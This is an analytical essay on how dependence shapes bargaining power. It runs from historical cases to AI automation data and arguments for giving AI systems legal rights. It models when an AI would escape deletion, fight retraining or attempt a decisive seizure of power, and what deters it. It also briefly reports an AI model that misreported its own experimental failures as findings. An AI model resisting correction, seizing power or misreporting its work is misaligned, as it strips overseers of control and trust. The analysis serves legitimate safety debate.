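Both rules lead to nearly the same final terms, but under the second the weaker side gets no early warning. Its terms stay the same while the stronger side's outside option rises from 20 to 50, then worsen twice as fast as under the first rule. A group in this position could wrongly conclude from decades of good terms that those terms were secure.

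The model assumes that both sides keep their agreements and that neither simply takes what it wants. It also treats each side as a single bargainer, though a people or a profession rarely acts as one.

### The Great Lakes: allies while there was a rival

Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) is a history of the country around the Great Lakes between 1650 and 1815. The Algonquian-speaking peoples, including the Ottawa, Potawatomi and Miami, sold furs to the French, married French traders and fought beside French soldiers. New France had only about 15,000 colonists in 1700, against roughly 250,000 in the English colonies, so it couldn't collect the furs or hold the region without these allies. The allies wanted guns, cloth and help against the Iroquois. White argues that because neither side could get its way by force, each had to persuade the other in terms the other would accept. These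 attempts, and often misunderstandings, produced shared customs that were new to both sides.

The way the French and their Native allies settled killings shows how much influence the allies had. French law required the killer's death, while the allies customarily compensated the victim's relatives with gifts or a captive. In 1706, a French priest and a French soldier died in fighting between the Ottawa and the Miami at Detroit. The French demanded the head of Le Pesant, the Ottawa leader they blamed, and the Ottawa handed him over the following year. He was about seventy and very fat, yet he soon escaped from the fort, which suggests that somebody let him. He returned to the Ottawa alive after the French had received a public submission.

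Britain conquered Canada in 1760, and the French were no longer there to compete for allies. Jeffery Amherst, the British commander, thought the customary gifts were bribes he no longer needed to pay, so he cut them and restricted the supply of gunpowder. In 1763 the peoples of the region went to war, captured eight British forts and besieged Detroit. Britain recalled Amherst, and his successors went back to using gifts and negotiation, much as the French had. In the model's terms, Amherst had acted as if Britain's outside option had jumped to about 85, but the war showed that governing the region without its inhabitants' consent was worth much less.

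American independence gave Britain a new rival, and Britain again wanted allies along the border with the United States, but it was not a reliable partner. When an American army defeated a confederacy of these peoples at Fallen Timbers in 1794, the commander of a nearby British fort refused to let the retreating warriors in because doing so might have started a war with the United States. Britain needed them again in the War of 1812. At the peace talks, its negotiators demanded a separate Native territory between the two powers, then dropped the demand.

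After 1815 neither power needed allies against the other. Ohio alone had grown from about 45,000 settlers in 1800 to more than 580,000 in 1820, and the settlers wanted land, which Native peoples could provide only by giving it up. Traders and Native women went on marrying, the fur trade continued, and Britain handed out annual presents for decades. The United States still forced many of the region's peoples west in the 1830s, when it also removed the Cherokee. The region's peoples lost their influence but survived as groups. Many communities stayed or returned, and their descendants live around the lakes today.

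Judged by what happened when the original conditions ended, this is a clear case of delay, and the delay was long. The peoples of southern New England, who had no comparable rival power to play off against the English, lost most of their influence more than a century earlier, after a war in 1675 and 1676. The comparison is rough, since New England also had far more settlers from the start.

Later historians have questioned whether the Great Lakes peoples were the weaker side in the early years. Michael Witgen and Michael McDonnell argue that the Anishinaabe peoples of the upper lakes dominated their region for much of this period, and that the French had to fit in with them. If so, some of the Anishinaabe's influence came from their own strength and not from French need. The outcome was the same either way, because that strength was not enough against half a million settlers, who far outnumbered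 the few thousand French they had dealt with before.

### Chinese officials under the Manchus

The Manchus took Beijing in 1644 and founded the Qing dynasty. Unlike the Americans, they had conquered a population more than a hundred times their own, and they wanted to tax it rather than replace it. Only the educated Chinese elite knew how to tax it. The new dynasty held its first civil service examination in Beijing in 1646, and it soon appointed a Chinese president alongside the Manchu one in each of the six central ministries.

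This gave Chinese officials a large part in government, but their influence had limits. In 1645 the court ordered Chinese men to shave their foreheads and wear the rest of their hair in a queue, as Manchu men did, on pain of death. Many saw this as a humiliation and a breach of their duty to their parents, and whole towns resisted. Manchu forces and their Chinese allies massacred the inhabitants of several, and the rule lasted almost as long as the dynasty. The court also tried to ban foot-binding but gave up in 1668. That retreat may owe less to officials' influence than to the difficulty of enforcement, because foot-binding went on inside the home, while soldiers could check a man's forehead in the street.

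The dynasty needed officials as a class, but it could replace almost any one of them. The examinations produced many more qualified men than there were posts, so an emperor who dismissed or executed a minister had others to choose from. Members of an indispensable profession can each have hardly any bargaining power unless they can refuse as a group to serve, and Chinese officials had no safe way to do that.

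The model better fits what happened when the dynasty's need for Chinese officials grew. The Taiping rebellion, which began in 1850, overran much of southern China, and the dynasty's regular forces could not stop it. The court had to let Chinese officials such as Zeng Guofan raise and pay their own provincial armies. Zeng's forces took the rebel capital in 1864, and Chinese governors kept much more control over money and troops afterwards than they had before the war. They gained this influence because the dynasty's alternatives had become worse, even though their ties to it were no closer.

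Historians disagree about how far the Manchus were absorbed. Ping-ti Ho argued in 1967 that the Qing dynasty succeeded because its early rulers systematically adopted Chinese culture and ways of governing, which he called sinicization. Evelyn Rawski disagreed in her 1996 presidential address to the Association for Asian Studies. Drawing on research that increasingly used Manchu-language records, she argued that the Qing succeeded because they kept their ties with other peoples of Inner Asia, such as the Mongols, and ruled Mongolia, Tibet and Xinjiang differently from the Chinese provinces. Ho replied in 1998 that this was a false choice, since the Manchus could cultivate the Mongols and still owe their hold on China to sinicization.

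Ho was right that the two are compatible, and a ruler can also adopt Confucian ritual for his Chinese subjects and still think of himself as a Manchu. But Rawski's evidence shows that Mongol allies and the banners, the hereditary military organisation to which the Manchus belonged, gave the emperors military force that did not depend on Chinese officials. To the extent that she is right about how much these mattered, the officials had less leverage than their numbers and skills suggest.

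Manchu has nearly died out as a spoken language, though a closely related dialect survives among the Sibe in Xinjiang. Yet long after most Manchus had switched to Chinese, the court could still dismiss any official in the empire. The Manchus were culturally absorbed into the larger Chinese population but kept the right to command it until the revolution of 1911. Because the dynasty needed Chinese administrators to the end, we can't tell from this case whether those administrators would have kept their influence once they were no longer needed.

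### The Mamluks: when the servants take over

In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt, al-Salih Ayyub, distrusted his relatives and the free soldiers he had inherited. He bought large numbers of enslaved boys and young men, mostly Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and had them trained as cavalry. The Arabic word for such a soldier, *mamluk*, means "owned". Mamluks converted to Islam and usually gained their freedom when their training ended, but they remained tied to the master who had raised them. The sultan trusted them because they had no family or land in Egypt. In the model's terms, their outside options were very poor.

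The Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub weakened his own position by coming to depend on his mamluks, or slave soldiers, for his defence. He died in November 1249, during an invasion by the French king Louis IX, which the mamluks did much to defeat. His son Turanshah then began to promote his own followers over them, and in May 1250 they killed him. They put al-Salih's widow on the throne, and then one of their own commanders.

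Turanshah made a mistake similar to Amherst's when he tried to do without a group that could still fight. But the mamluks were armed and organised in the capital, so they could do more than restore their old terms. Chinese officials were also hard to replace, which gave them bargaining power too, but until the Taiping war they had no regiments of their own and could not act together by force as the mamluks could. A group that sees itself being replaced also has a reason to act before the replacement is complete, since it will never again be in so strong a position.

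The Mamluk regime defeated the Mongols in 1260, drove the crusaders from their last mainland strongholds in 1291, and lasted until the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517. The mamluks' influence therefore long outlasted the emergency that had made al-Salih's soldiers indispensable, although by then they were no longer the weaker side. After the conquest, the Ottomans left mamluk households a large role in governing the province. That role ended in 1811, when the governor Muhammad Ali, who had troops of his own, invited their leaders to a ceremony in Cairo and had them killed.

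Mamluks' sons usually could not enter the leading regiments, so the ruling class renewed itself by buying more boys. The peoples from whom slave traders took those boys gained little when some of them became sultans. The case is also an uncomfortable model for AI, because a society that relies on capable machines for its defence and administration would be in al-Salih's position, not that of his soldiers.

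### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the same reasoning to everybody at once. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. That need limits how badly the systems can treat people. Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

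Coffee is the paper's example for the economy. A person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, shippers and baristas all gain from supplying it, and the buyer has money mainly because someone pays for the buyer's work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages stop, and so does much of the spending that directs production towards what people want.

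Earlier machines replaced particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it may do those other tasks too. Firms that insist on human decisions would lose to firms that don't. AI systems can be copied, while a human expert takes years to train, and governments tax and regulate human labour much more heavily than AI. People and employers may also stop investing in skills they expect to become worthless, which would make people easier to replace even before the machines are good enough.

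All of this can happen even if AI obeys people and doesn't seek power, and even if people don't become poorer at first. Suppose AI expands the economy in the bargaining model from 100 to 1,000, and the side that owns or runs the machines could produce 900 alone. People whose outside option is still 10 would get 10 + 45 = 55, which is more than the 45 they had before, but their share would fall from 45% to 5.5%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, which reduces people's outside option. If that option fell to zero and the other side could produce the full 1,000 alone, people would get nothing.

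Comparative advantage might still leave people something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee that what they earn will cover the price of food.

The usual remedy is redistribution, such as a basic income funded by taxing AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people would then depend on the state instead of on employers. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has to keep them healthy, educated and fairly willing to cooperate. If its revenue comes from AI instead, it has much less reason to give citizens a say, and AI may also give it new ways to influence what they believe.

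Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Wilbin that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them as workers and soldiers. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. When basic income has a fixed budget, one person's gain is another's loss, and the government has to decide whose way of life deserves support. Duvenaud also expects people without jobs to have more time to protest. He thinks many governments would respond by restricting these people's freedoms, since the state would no longer need them to move about freely and get to work.

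States funded mainly by oil are the nearest existing test of this argument. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil income tend to be less democratic, as the argument predicts. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that oil had not generally made them less democratic than they would otherwise have been. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in the North Sea, and it still is one. Such countries suggest that institutions can survive a change in how they are funded. They don't settle the matter, because a government with oil money still needs people to work as soldiers, nurses and police officers.

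Retired people also don't fit the theory well. Few employers need them, yet they have a great deal of influence in many democracies, because they vote and because working people have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Neither Great Lakes peoples nor mamluks could count on the other side to identify with them in this way. Whether AI systems, or the few people who control them, would identify with everyone else is a separate question from whether they need anyone.

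Owning the machines could also protect people, if enough people owned them. Duvenaud compares owners who no longer understand or run the economy to kings who became figureheads, and he doubts that others would respect these owners' property forever. But he concedes that he has no decisive argument against humans keeping a small income from that property indefinitely.

### A critique: where is the opposition?

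Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one are technologically deterministic because they treat technology as the driving force and society as the thing it acts on. According to Jedlička, they include positive feedback, which reinforces a change, but no negative feedback, which holds it back. In these accounts, firms adopt AI, grow richer, influence governments and adopt more AI, while society slides towards disaster without serious opposition.

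Jedlička finds this implausible because people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its accounts were sound. Similarly, the expectation of being replaced could produce political movements, bans or open conflict well before AI can replace most people. He calls such a disruption a social singularity, in contrast to the technological singularity, a hypothetical threshold in the development of AI itself. He adds that many outcomes are possible because countries may adopt AI at different speeds, early choices can become hard to reverse, and people may grow attached to AI systems or react against pressure to use them.

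He is right that a smooth decline is only one possibility, and the historical cases support him. Someone extrapolating from British policy in 1761 would not have predicted the gifts of 1765, because they would have left out the war. Kulveit and colleagues also rely heavily on the claim that those who resist automation will lose to those who don't. Whether they do depends on how hard states and firms compete, which is partly a political choice.

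But they do consider opposition. They ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer that people might not, because the wealth that automation creates can be spent on changing laws and opinions. Duvenaud goes further and expects a great deal of protest. The disagreement is over whether opposition would work, and Jedlička's examples of conflict and social reaction come from societies that still needed their members. A general strike is frightening because the work stops, so if machines would carry on with the work, a strike would have no more force than a demonstration.

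So his objection is strongest for the period before replacement. People who expect to lose their bargaining position can use it beforehand to secure rules that limit how far others may do without them, or rights that don't depend on their usefulness. It is unclear whether such rules would last. The war of 1763 won the Great Lakes peoples another half-century of influence, but it did not protect them once both surrounding powers had stopped needing allies.

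### How much human work AI can now replace

In the near term, AI changes the bargain between people. The more of its staff's work an employer can have AI do, the better the employer's outside option when negotiating with them.

Some of the most detailed figures come from AI companies' own research departments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps, complete the tasks that researchers give them. In October, agents working without human intervention finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

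The averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which involve monitoring a model while it learns, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

OpenAI came close to asking about an outside option in one of its survey questions. The median answer from 101 people was to give up 40% of their team in return for having the best agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, and it involved a smaller team with agents rather than agents alone. Even so, the answer suggests that agents are a good substitute for many of the respondents' colleagues.

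The work left to humans is mostly direction and judgement. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that planning made up only a tiny part of what agents produced, and that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue, but they needed one another less for routine help. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

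The same report points out that as agents take over some tasks, the least automatable ones become the bottleneck, which can strengthen the people who do them. If a project fails without one remaining human step, an employer who has automated everything else still has no good alternative to a deal with the person who does that step, so that person can ask for a lot. The protection disappears once AI can do the step. It also covers only the people whose work is the bottleneck, and their former colleagues may already have lost their jobs.

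Tests outside the AI companies had similar results. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October, the two best models met 65% of those standards on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models. In general, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgement.

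In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and none met the employee standard. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

An employee whose work a model can do to 65% of the required standard may notice little change, since somebody still has to find and fix what the model gets wrong. Once the model reaches the standard, the employer can give it the whole task. This has already happened with basic charts, which Epoch dropped from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got them right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. For a single task, then, the second rule in the table seems closer to the truth than the first, because the employee's influence changes little for a long time and then drops suddenly.

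AI is further from replacing people in freelance work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, worth $144,000 in total. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index began. About eight months later it did so on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*; The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the figure as 16.1%. A client would still need a person for about five projects in six, but the share that AI can do has grown more than sixfold.

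Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, warns against forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade. One such extrapolation implied that by September the best AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data on its own research. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible as the researcher first described them, so 12 minutes probably understates what the agents can do. But an employer who wants to do without staff needs reliability on this kind of messy work, and a system that fails one time in five still needs somebody to catch its failures.

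Humans may not stay needed even for their ideas. OpenAI's staff credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they examined. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about training, though they still complained about agents' research judgement. The Rundown AI reports that one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

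## The argument for sharing law and property with AI

AI may take over much of the work that makes humans useful, but for now humans still write the laws. Salib and Goldstein make the most detailed case for using that power to give AI systems legal rights, in an article that the *Virginia Law Review* has published. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI systems about as capable as humans will probably have goals that partly conflict with human ones.
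2. Under present law, each side does best by disempowering the other, and neither can credibly promise not to.
3. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue, courts could enforce small trades between them and humans.
4. Both sides gain from every such trade, and in the long run these gains exceed what either could win by attacking.
5. Both sides would therefore choose to keep trading.

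The argument applies only to AI systems of moderate power, which humans can't reliably control but which can't easily defeat humans either. Humans can switch off weaker systems. Salib and Goldstein think that much stronger ones would kill us whether or not they had rights.

### Why each side would attack

An AI system is now the property of its maker. A system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement with an overlap of 80%, so the company has good reason to delete or retrain it. Either would stop the system from pursuing its goals, so a system that can plan has good reason to escape or fight back. If it does, the police and the courts will take the owner's side, and the system will have most of society against it. A partial attack would only provoke a counterattack, so Salib and Goldstein assume that each side would try to disable the other permanently.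 They illustrate the result with invented payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

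Threatening to punish AIs wouldn't help, because they already expect to lose everything. A law against deleting them might help, but only for some payoffs. If humans could take 5,000 from AIs that don't resist, they could give back 1,500, and the AIs would do better to obey than to fight for 1,000. But suppose humans gained a little less from attacking, only 3,999. They would have to give back at least 1,000 to prevent a fight, which would leave them with at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. Humans would also lose whatever the law gave the AIs, so the AIs would have reason to doubt that it would last.

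### Many small promises instead of one large one

A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce ordinary contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked, and sue if the humans didn't provide the time. The AI would need property rights to keep its earnings, and the right to sue for harm so that nobody could threaten it into a bad deal. Corporations already have these rights, though they aren't human.

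In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan asked whether reputation could do the job of law, since people rarely go to court over small purchases. Salib answered that reputation works best in close communities where the same people keep dealing with each other, and that a large economy of strangers needs law. Filan also doubted that companies would build AIs that could leave them. Salib suggested that an AI might owe its maker 15 or 20% of its revenue until the investors had earned a fixed return.

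In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gains 3 from each trade. After 1,667 trades it has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. They leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if the discounting is steep enough, no number of trades is enough. If a gain one round from now is worth d times as much as the same gain today, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − d). With d = 0.99 this is only 300, and it exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. Two sides that trade daily can discount the future by about 20% a year and still meet this condition, but if they trade yearly, they can hardly discount it at all. Larger trades would make the condition easier to meet, and Salib and Goldstein stress that their numbers are only illustrative.

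Once AIs have rights, peace is a stable outcome, but so is conflict, because each side still does best by attacking if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights while AIs are still weak. Humans would then be giving up something they could have kept, which would show that they meant to cooperate.

Barnett illustrates the incentive with an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to own as many paperclips as possible. If it steals, it risks being deactivated and getting no more paperclips. If it can own property, it can earn money and buy them openly. One commenter replied that an AI that could own property and also get away with crimes might end up with even more paperclips. For instance, it might secretly start a pandemic that made it richer if it thought the chance of getting caught was low enough. Barnett expected the economic damage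 and the human backlash to deter this, at least in the short run.

### When a seizure ends the game

In an ordinary repeated game, a cheat has to face the victim again. A grocer who sells rotten fruit loses customers, so the grocer has a reason to stay honest. The threat of retaliation doesn't deter a decisive seizure, because the victim can no longer carry it out. Salib and Goldstein recognise that an attack ends the game, but in their model the winner gets a single payoff of 5,000, while trade produces payoffs for as long as it lasts. In practice, an AI that seized land, power stations and chip factories could keep using them.

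A modified version of their model can include this. Suppose an AI gains R per period from trade. It loses C once if it attempts a seizure, which succeeds with probability p. A successful seizure yields S per period from then on, and a failed one yields nothing. The AI discounts future gains by a factor of d per period.

- Trading forever is worth R + dR + d²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − d).
- Attempting a seizure is worth pS/(1 − d) − C.
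- The AI therefore prefers trade when C > (pS − R)/(1 − d).

The table shows how high the cost must be when trade pays 3 per period and a successful seizure pays 5.

| Chance of success (p) | Cost needed for trade to win, d = 0.9 | Cost needed for trade to win, d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | None |
| 0.7 | Above 5 | Above 50 |
| 0.9 | Above 15 | Above 150 |
| 1 | Above 20 | Above 200 |

If a seizure has a 50% chance of success, the AI does better by trading, even when seizing costs nothing. Above 60%, only the cost of a seizure can deter it. Patience then makes seizure more attractive, because a patient AI cares more about the extra 2 it could have in every later period, whereas in ordinary repeated games patience usually makes cooperation easier.

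An AI that seizes everything gains the use of human property but loses whatever humans contributed through trade. If the AI is nearly certain to succeed, trade is safe only if the human contribution is worth more to it than the property, or if it would lose enough in seizing that property. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from a similar rule. At first glance, an AI with the power to take human property would do so if the property, minus what the AI would lose by stealing it, was worth more than anything the humans might produce with it. In the earlier bargaining model, people kept what they had even when the stronger side no longer needed them, but here the stronger side can take that too.

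Salib and Goldstein expect seizure to remain unattractive to AIs for a long time. An AI would have to be almost sure that it could win with cheap weapons that left the world's resources intact, and that it could do so before humans destroyed those resources out of spite. Humans could make this harder with a system that crippled the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Even an unreliable off switch would help, because it would lower the AI's chance of winning. Threats like these work better if AIs have rights, since an AI that expects deletion anyway has little to lose. But the need for such threats also means that shared law isn't enough by itself, and that humans have to remain able to carry them out.

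If AIs improve faster than humans, p will rise over time. Filan recalled a Cold War argument, which he tentatively attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that if the United States was going to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, it might as well do so today. Humans who expect AIs to attack once they are strong enough have a reason to strike first, and AIs that foresee this have a reason to strike even sooner.

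Salib said that Filan should be "medium worried". He agreed that if both sides could predict when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would probably fight now. But he thought the end of trade might be too far off or too uncertain to affect anyone's plans. He pointed out that the United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources but buys its coffee instead, because even an easy war costs something. The example shows that a large difference in power needn't lead to conquest. However, a conqueror of Guatemala would need people to grow the coffee, and an AI that could grow its own would have less reason to avoid war.

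Salib's other answer is that humans could use the years of peace to change what follows, by making an AI's rights conditional on its accepting rules that slow AI progress. Salib and Goldstein also suggest forbidding AIs to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They would deny AIs any general right to privacy or to copy themselves. They concede that without such limits, an AI might use its income to become strong enough to win a war it would earlier have risked losing. Rights would then have delayed the conflict and made it worse for humans.

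### Comparative advantage and the price of food

Trade can keep the peace for long only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans might, even after AIs become better at everything. They give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but half an hour of her time is worth $500, so she should hire Betty. Betty has a comparative advantage in doing taxes because she gives up less to do them.

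The same reasoning can apply to humans and AIs. Suppose a person can clean 10 racks of computer servers a day, and a robot belonging to an AI can clean 100. If the robot could instead earn $5,000 a day at other work, each rack it cleans costs the AI $50 in lost earnings. The AI would gain by paying the person less than $50 a rack, or $500 a day, to do the cleaning.

This wage depends on robots being scarce. If the AI can build and run another robot for $50 a day, cleaning a rack costs it only 50 cents, and the person can't earn more than $5 a day. Both still gain from the trade, since the AI saves a little and the person earns something, but the person can't live on $5 a day if food and shelter cost $10.

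A comment under the forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* also says that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not what anyone gets paid. The commenter adds that about a billion people in Africa already can't afford a healthy diet. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives the example of horses, which still have some uses but are far fewer than before the car. Although Barnett is one of the main defenders of rights for AIs, his *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) also takes that possibility seriously.

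Salib conceded the point in the interview, saying that if far more people wanted jobs than there were jobs left, "the labor gets bid down to almost zero and everybody dies". He also accepted Filan's suggestion that explaining a task to a human might take an AI more effort than doing it. For example, a server room might be so specialised that the AI would have to explain which broom to use on which part. Salib regards future wages as an open question, and his argument requires only that neither side find it obvious that profitable trade will end. A peace that depends on this uncertainty could end once one side worked out whether trade would stay profitable.

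Salib and Goldstein also argue that humans would be better off if AIs were short of computer chips than if they were short of energy. If AIs are short of chips, they gain by leaving other work to people, who don't need advanced chips to live. If they are short of energy, people compete with them for it, and an AI would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would solve the energy problem, perhaps with fusion reactors, and then run short of chips instead. But an AI that can build fusion reactors may also be able to build many more chip factories and robots, which would also end the shortages that support human wages.

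Wages might fall for AIs as well. In a comment on Barnett's moral argument for AI autonomy, Lukas Finnveden expected people to make so many copies of AIs that competition would push their pay down to the cost of running them. He didn't see how AIs would acquire much wealth, since humans begin with all of it. Barnett saw nothing inherently wrong with subsistence wages for AIs, and thought they might earn more at first, or for longer if regulation limited copying. But low pay is a problem for Salib and Goldstein's argument, because an AI that earns only its running costs has little to lose by attacking.

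### A law that AIs need for themselves

People who own land or shares don't have to live on wages, as long as others respect their property. An older argument by the economist Robin Hanson builds on this. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he writes that while robots are not vastly more capable than humans, we should want them to be as capable as possible, provided they obey the law. He thinks it matters most that both sides settle disputes under the same law, so that robots don't turn to predation or revolution. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he replies to the philosopher David Chalmers that our fear of beings with different values comes from ancestors who could keep the peace only with people they knew. Since then, humans have developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, which also work between strangers.

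In Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson compares humans in the later period, when robots are far more capable, to people choosing a country in which to retire. Retirees have few skills to offer, he says, so they care mainly that the inhabitants respect their property. If robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, humans could live well on what they own.

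Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, Hanson's doesn't depend on human labour keeping its value. If AIs rely on property law to deal with one another, robbing humans could damage a system that all the AIs need, because each might wonder whether it would be robbed next. This raises C in the formula. If Hanson is right, human property would be safe even after humans had stopped being useful.

Barnett adds that AIs may expect newer systems to overtake them, which would give them a reason to support norms that protect the less capable. He compares this to how people protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old themselves.

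Both arguments require that AIs can't easily deny humans the legal protections they give one another. The commenter who raised the pandemic expected selfish and competent AIs to agree to take everything humans owned. The AIs could still enforce contracts with one another, as human societies have done while denying legal rights to particular groups. The commenter also thought a few AIs, or even one, might come to hold most of the power. A single dominant AI would not need laws to govern dealings among AIs.

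Barnett and the commenter also disagreed about why property law works among humans. The commenter thinks that almost everyone has an innate desire to fit in, so most judges and police officers stay honest without calculating whether they would gain from corruption. A society of AIs without this desire would have to guard against everybody, including those who enforced the rules. Barnett thinks people mostly obey norms because cheating fails. As an example of cheating that worked, he cites the many students who began using ChatGPT to cheat in school. Schools can respond by supervising exams, but humans might not have the power to restore property law if AIs stopped obeying it.

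*AI welfare vs. AI rights*, the third post in Barnett's series, compares humans and AIs to human groups of unequal power because, unlike humans and animals, they will be able to talk and negotiate with each other. Large countries, for example, often trade with small ones instead of invading them. A commenter objected that slaveholders in North America could talk to the people they enslaved, while adults protect infants, who can't negotiate. Even when both sides can negotiate, the stronger one still needs a reason to want an agreement.

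### What the defenders promise

Even if all this works, human influence could eventually fall to a very low level in the peaceful disempowerment that Barnett defends. He wouldn't call the change peaceful if AIs stole humanity's wealth or made the planet too hot for people to live on. His definition therefore excludes the outcomes that critics fear most, but whether humans would avoid them depends on the incentives discussed above.

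Barnett thinks individuals could gain even while humanity loses its dominance. Like Duvenaud, he cites the landowning aristocracy, but he draws a more hopeful lesson. Many aristocrats invested in the new industries and prospered while their class lost power. Neither writer suggests that the class as a whole kept its power, and their accounts are compatible, since some families can do well while the average falls behind.

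Barnett accepts this loss on moral grounds. He asks readers to imagine parents who have their children genetically engineered to serve them, and who forcibly rewrite the preferences of any child who develops other wishes. Most people would be horrified, and he thinks treating sophisticated AIs this way would be wrong for the same reason. If such AIs deserve the same freedom as human adults, then some loss of human dominance may be the result of treating them fairly. Guillaume Corlouer replied that sophisticated AIs might have no conscious experience, in which case handing them the future could be a serious mistake. Barnett gives more weight to an entity's preferences than to whether it is conscious.

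In his exchange with the commenter, Barnett said he thought humans could get a "comfortable retirement" even in a less than ideal future, and that this would make creating such AIs worthwhile to him. This is a claim about welfare, so someone who cares about influence could accept it and still regard the outcome as a defeat.

Salib and Goldstein don't promise humans lasting influence. They take no firm position on whether AIs should vote, and point out that foreign companies and immigrants can own property and enforce contracts without full political rights. Governments rarely tax these groups so heavily that their rights become worthless, because that would destroy the gains from dealing with them. If humans one day held property under laws that AIs controlled, the same restraint might protect humans while they had something to trade. Once they had nothing to trade, humans would depend on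 the AIs' own need for the law.

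## Historical tests of shared law and institutions

Robin Hanson and Matthew Barnett hope that stronger AIs would need the law too much to exclude humans from it. Stronger peoples have often shared law with weaker ones, and some of these arrangements outlasted the conditions that produced them. The cases of the Cherokee Nation, Hawaii and Tonga, Māori in New Zealand, Scotland, and the princes of India differ in what the two sides shared, who could change the rules, and who would enforce them. These differences mattered most when the stronger side came to want something the rules forbade.

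### The Cherokee Nation: a victory in court

In the 1820s most Cherokee lived in what is now northern Georgia and the neighbouring states. Their treaties with the United States recognised their borders and promised them protection. In 1827 they adopted a written constitution modelled largely on the American one, with a two-house legislature, a principal chief and a supreme court. The constitution made the land the common property of the nation, so individuals could farm it but not sell it to outsiders. The Cherokee soon had a newspaper in their own script, and some of them grew cotton with enslaved labour, as their white neighbours did.

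Georgia's leaders saw the Cherokee constitution as a provocation because it set up a permanent government on land they claimed. The state extended its own laws over Cherokee country, declared Cherokee laws void and barred Cherokee witnesses from testifying against white people. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which authorised the president to exchange Native land in the east for land beyond the Mississippi. The House approved it by 102 votes to 97, and no Cherokee had a vote in Congress or in Georgia's legislature.

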